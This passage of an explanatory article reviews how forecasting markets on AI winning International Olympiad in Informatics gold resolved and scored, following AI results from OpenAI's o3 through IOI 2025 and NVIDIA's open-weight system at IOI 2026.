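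OpenAI did not give the date of the test either, but it must have taken place by February 2025, when OpenAI published the result. OpenAI wrote that it "strictly adhered to the official IOI rules", but the only rule it specified was the limit of 50 submissions. It did not say whether o3 finished each set of three problems within five hours. With enough hardware, o3 probably could have, because the samples can run in parallel. In the Codeforces simulations, OpenAI used human solving times in place of o3's own, and found that o3's real thinking time on a very large cluster would have given it a higher rating.

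## How the predictions resolved and scored, 2025 to 2026

o1-ioi's relaxed score of 362.14 points did not settle any of the forecasting questions. On the page of the "before 2025" market on Manifold, someone linked to a post on X from 14 September 2024, two days after the o1 release, and a trader called Lorec asked whether gold by "this method" would be valid. Lorec assumed not. Another trader confirmed it, citing the limit of 50 submissions per problem.

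No price survives from the days around the release, so it is hard to tell whether traders took o1-ioi as good or bad news. By November the price was under 10%, according to a trader who was buying YES at the time. There would be no new olympiad before the deadline, so YES could win only if somebody ran a much better model on the Alexandria problems, under the proper limits, within a few weeks.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. The trader who had been buying YES expected some members of the public to get access in time to run the test. That did not happen, and the trader later admitted to having "jumped the gun". The trader was still pleased with the purchases made below 10%, which suggests that the price rose after the announcement, but no figure for that survives either.

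The traders also argued about what could still count. JonathanMannhart thought the question might require an entry in the actual contest, which had ended in September. AdamK quoted the Metaculus terms to show that a later test on the 2024 problems would also count. Others thought AdamK was ignoring the deadline, and one wrote that AdamK was "throwing away $1,000". Eventually someone explained that both sides were right, because a later test would count if it took place before 1 January.

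### The resolutions

Manifold resolved its "before 2025" market to NO on 1 January 2025, after 245 people had traded in it. Metaculus later resolved its question to 3 February 2025, which appears to be the day OpenAI submitted *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, the paper that reported o3's gold-level score.

The date is uncertain because the Metaculus criteria depend on when a system competed well enough, not when its developer reported it, and OpenAI never said when it ran the test. A trader had noted in December that a model released that month but evaluated in January would come too late. By the same logic, if OpenAI ran o3 on the problems in December and spent January writing the paper, the first gold came in 2024 and the market should have resolved YES. OpenAI used a later version of o3 for the IOI problems than for its Codeforces tests, which makes a January test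 more likely but does not prove it. Manifold's terms used whatever date Metaculus chose, so the market's NO resolution stood.

The "before 2026" market had only 27 traders, and for weeks none of them reacted to the paper. The user who posted it on Manifold wrote that o3 had reached gold "as of last month", which dates the comment to March. The user was disappointed that "apparently nobody on manifold noticed until now". Another comment was that the Metaculus question had resolved. The market resolved YES on 18 April, 74 days after the result.

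A copy of Manifold's "before 2027" page from the same month still showed a price of 86%. No later copy shows how that market ended, but its terms required it to resolve yes once Metaculus had settled on a date in 2025. The price was probably 14 points below 100% because traders weren't paying attention, and perhaps also because some doubted that the result would stand.

### How far off Metaculus was

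The last community median on Metaculus was 28 November 2025, 298 days after the official resolution date of 3 February 2025. The 42 forecasters together put the middle half of their probability between 1 March 2025 and 17 December 2026, so the official date fell 26 days before that range began.

That is a mild miss, since a well-calibrated forecaster should see a quarter of all events arrive before the lower quartile. The crowd had also given close to a 25% chance to a date this early, when the newest IOI problems were the ones on which o1-ioi had missed bronze. However, Metaculus doesn't date the final median, which may include forecasts from people who had already updated on o1 or the o3 announcement, so it would be too generous to credit that median to the forecasters of early 2024.

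If only a live contest result counts, the crowd's forecast was more accurate. OpenAI reached gold level at IOI 2025 at the end of July, four months before the crowd's median date and well inside the middle half of its forecast.

Metaculus also gave the crowd a baseline score of 4.2 and a peer score of 0.9. The baseline score compares a forecast with a flat one that spreads its probability evenly over all the dates allowed. On a date question it is

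50 × ln(p/q),

where p is the probability density that the crowd put on the correct date and q is the density of the flat forecast. A forecast no better than the flat one scores zero. The peer score makes the same comparison with the other forecasters, averaged over all of them.

Both scores are tiny mainly because the question was due to stay open until 31 December 2079. Metaculus normally averages a score over a question's whole scheduled period and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. When the event happened, 874 of the question's 20,928 days had passed, or about 4.2%. Dividing the scores by that share gives averages for the time the question was live of about 100 for the baseline score and about 22 for the peer score.

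A baseline score of 100 means that the crowd put about 7.4 times as much probability density on the correct date as the flat forecast did, since 50 × ln(7.4) is roughly 100. The flat forecast is easy to beat because it gives 2075 the same probability as 2025. The peer score is a harder test, and a score of 22 means that the crowd's density was about 1.5 times a typical forecaster's. But a combined forecast usually beats most of the people in it, so neither score is much evidence of special foresight.

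### How much depended on 33 days

For a yes/no market, the Brier score is the squared difference between the price and the outcome, with YES as 1 and NO as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Three prices for "before 2025" have at least approximate dates.

| Price of YES | Period | Brier score with the actual outcome, NO | Brier score if the outcome had been YES |
|---|---|---|---|
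| 40.15% | Spring to autumn 2023 | 0.161 | 0.358 |
| 12% | Around the end of 2023 | 0.014 | 0.774 |
| Under 10% | November to early December 2024 | Below 0.010 | Above 0.810 |

Scored against the actual outcome, the traders' forecasts became steadily more accurate, and the last price was nearly perfect. But OpenAI's result was dated 3 February, only 33 days after the deadline. If it had been dated December, the ranking would have been reversed, and the 2023 price of 40% would have scored best. The right-hand column also applies if the score with 10,000 submissions counts as gold, because OpenAI reported that score in September 2024.

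A single outcome can't show whether 10% was the right price. A trader could believe that gold was very close and still doubt that it would happen, and that a company would report it, before New Year. The table mostly shows that a good Brier score on this market is weak evidence of understanding AI progress, since a person who thought AI gold was decades away would have scored slightly better than one who expected it in February.

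Prices from late 2024 in the "before 2026" market would be a fairer comparison, but none have survived. The 86% forecast for "before 2027" has an excellent Brier score of 0.020 if the market resolved YES, but traders made it after the event had already happened.

### Whether OpenAI's own test should have counted

An AI can't win a real IOI medal, and the IOI's committees decide whether it may take part at all. A question that required an official entry could have stayed open long after AI systems were good enough. The Metaculus criteria avoided this by accepting tests outside the contest. Others can also repeat such a test once a model is available, as Hugging Face did with o1.

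The main objection is that OpenAI could try several versions of a model, publish the one that passed, and choose when to publish, whereas a student gets one attempt on a fixed date. There is no evidence that OpenAI discarded failed attempts, but the question had no rule to prevent it. The general public could not yet use o3 in February 2025, so outsiders could not easily repeat the test, and Metaculus had only OpenAI's word that the model had not seen the solutions.

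Metaculus was right to accept the result under the terms it had written. Those terms did not require an independent supervisor, and o3 had cleared the gold threshold with 50 submissions per problem. The resolution's exact date is less well supported, because the date was known only as early 2025, according to OpenAI. Metaculus needed a specific day, and the market on Manifold depended on it.

Rejecting the o3 result would probably have changed the answer by only six months.

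### IOI 2025

OpenAI entered the next olympiad, in Sucre, Bolivia, under the same limits as the 330 human contestants and outscored all but five of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). This time OpenAI had not trained a model for the contest. It used several general-purpose reasoning models, the best of which had just reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and chose the submissions with another model and a simple rule. In one year OpenAI rose from the 49th percentile to the 98th with a much simpler system.

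The problems were new, which removed the main worry about o3's score, but supervision was still a concern. OpenAI competed in the online track, where participation was verified "only by the honour system", according to the IOI committee's minutes (IOI, 2025). IOI staff supervised the companies that competed on site and checked such things as internet access. An online entrant could say that it had followed the students' time and submission limits, but had to add that nobody had verified or supervised its system for human interaction.

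The committee also wanted to approve every announcement and made the companies wait a week after the closing ceremony, so that AI would not "chew up the headlines". It told them not to mention other AI companies. OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu nevertheless announced that OpenAI's system had beaten all the other AI entrants. She didn't name any of them, but she came close to breaking the rule.

Many national delegations were unhappy, mostly because they had heard so little about the plan for AI companies to take part. IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025) list OpenAI among the olympiad's new sponsors, and delegates who asked how much the AI companies were paying to participate did not get a figure. The IOI's president apologised for the poor communication. He said one company was competing on site and four remotely, although the committee had earlier heard of only two remote entrants. In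 a straw poll, a solid majority were "mostly okay" with going ahead.

After the contest, delegates voted 32 to 1 for the idea of future AI competitions, and there was strong pressure to allow only on-site entries. The scientific committee recommended the same, with companies bringing their own hardware and the IOI enforcing the limits. This would rule out hidden human help but might also restrict how much computing power a company could use. The Metaculus question did not limit computing power.

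OpenAI's unsupervised result is still better evidence than the o3 paper. The company had to answer problems it hadn't seen while the contest was running, and it couldn't wait for a better model. Anyone who doubts the gold would have to suspect that people at OpenAI secretly helped.

### Open models and IOI 2026

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) noted in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that GenCluster, a system from the chip maker NVIDIA, was the first to reach gold level with an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Like o1-ioi, GenCluster generated many programs and then selected among them.

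Ficek and colleagues' own system makes better use of the 50 submissions. It uses the feedback to write better programs, whereas o1-ioi had used it to choose among programs it had already written. For each problem, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the system submits ten that differ from each other. It then shows the model some of those programs with the points they earned on each subtask, and the model writes another 200. After five rounds, the system has used all 50 submissions.

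On the IOI 2025 problems, where gold required 438.3 points, the larger of two NVIDIA models averaged 343.9 after the first round and 502.0 after the fifth. The smaller model, which uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, rose from 360.6 to 468.2. These tests were retrospective, like o3's, and NVIDIA had removed the IOI 2025 problems from its own training data for both models.

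NVIDIA then ran a version of the larger model during IOI 2026 in Tashkent, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4 of 600 points. The gold threshold was 361.12 (IOI, 2026). The best of the 375 contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ficek and colleagues believe the model was the first AI to beat every human contestant on an IOI problem set.

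Luck could hardly explain the large lead over the gold threshold, but the lead over Xu was less secure. When NVIDIA ran its standard procedure five more times after the contest, the scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one of those runs would have finished behind Xu. The comparison also doesn't account for computing resources, as Ficek and colleagues acknowledge. NVIDIA used up to 760 of its GB300 chips at once. In the last round, it generated 1,000 programs per problem and ranked them with test inputs and scoring scripts that the model had written, a procedure much closer to o1-ioi's.

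NVIDIA followed the students' limits on time, submissions and internet access, but it was not an official entrant and the IOI did not supervise the run. It is unclear whether there was an official AI contest in Tashkent, and no official AI results are known. According to IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026), the president intended to hold one, but the secretary pointed out that the committee had not agreed to it. The committee set up a working group, and one member said it would need a clear plan by June. Raxmatullayeva's *From code to reasoning* (2026), a report from Tashkent on how AI was changing programming contests, did not mention an AI competition. Xu told her that he now studies how AI systems approach problems as part of his training.

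By November 2026 the best general models no longer needed the 50 submissions. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) tests models on 18 problems from three olympiads. A model can write and run its own tests but gets no feedback from the official grader, which scores only its final program. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 100%. The set includes the six problems from Tashkent, which became public only after the companies had trained these models.
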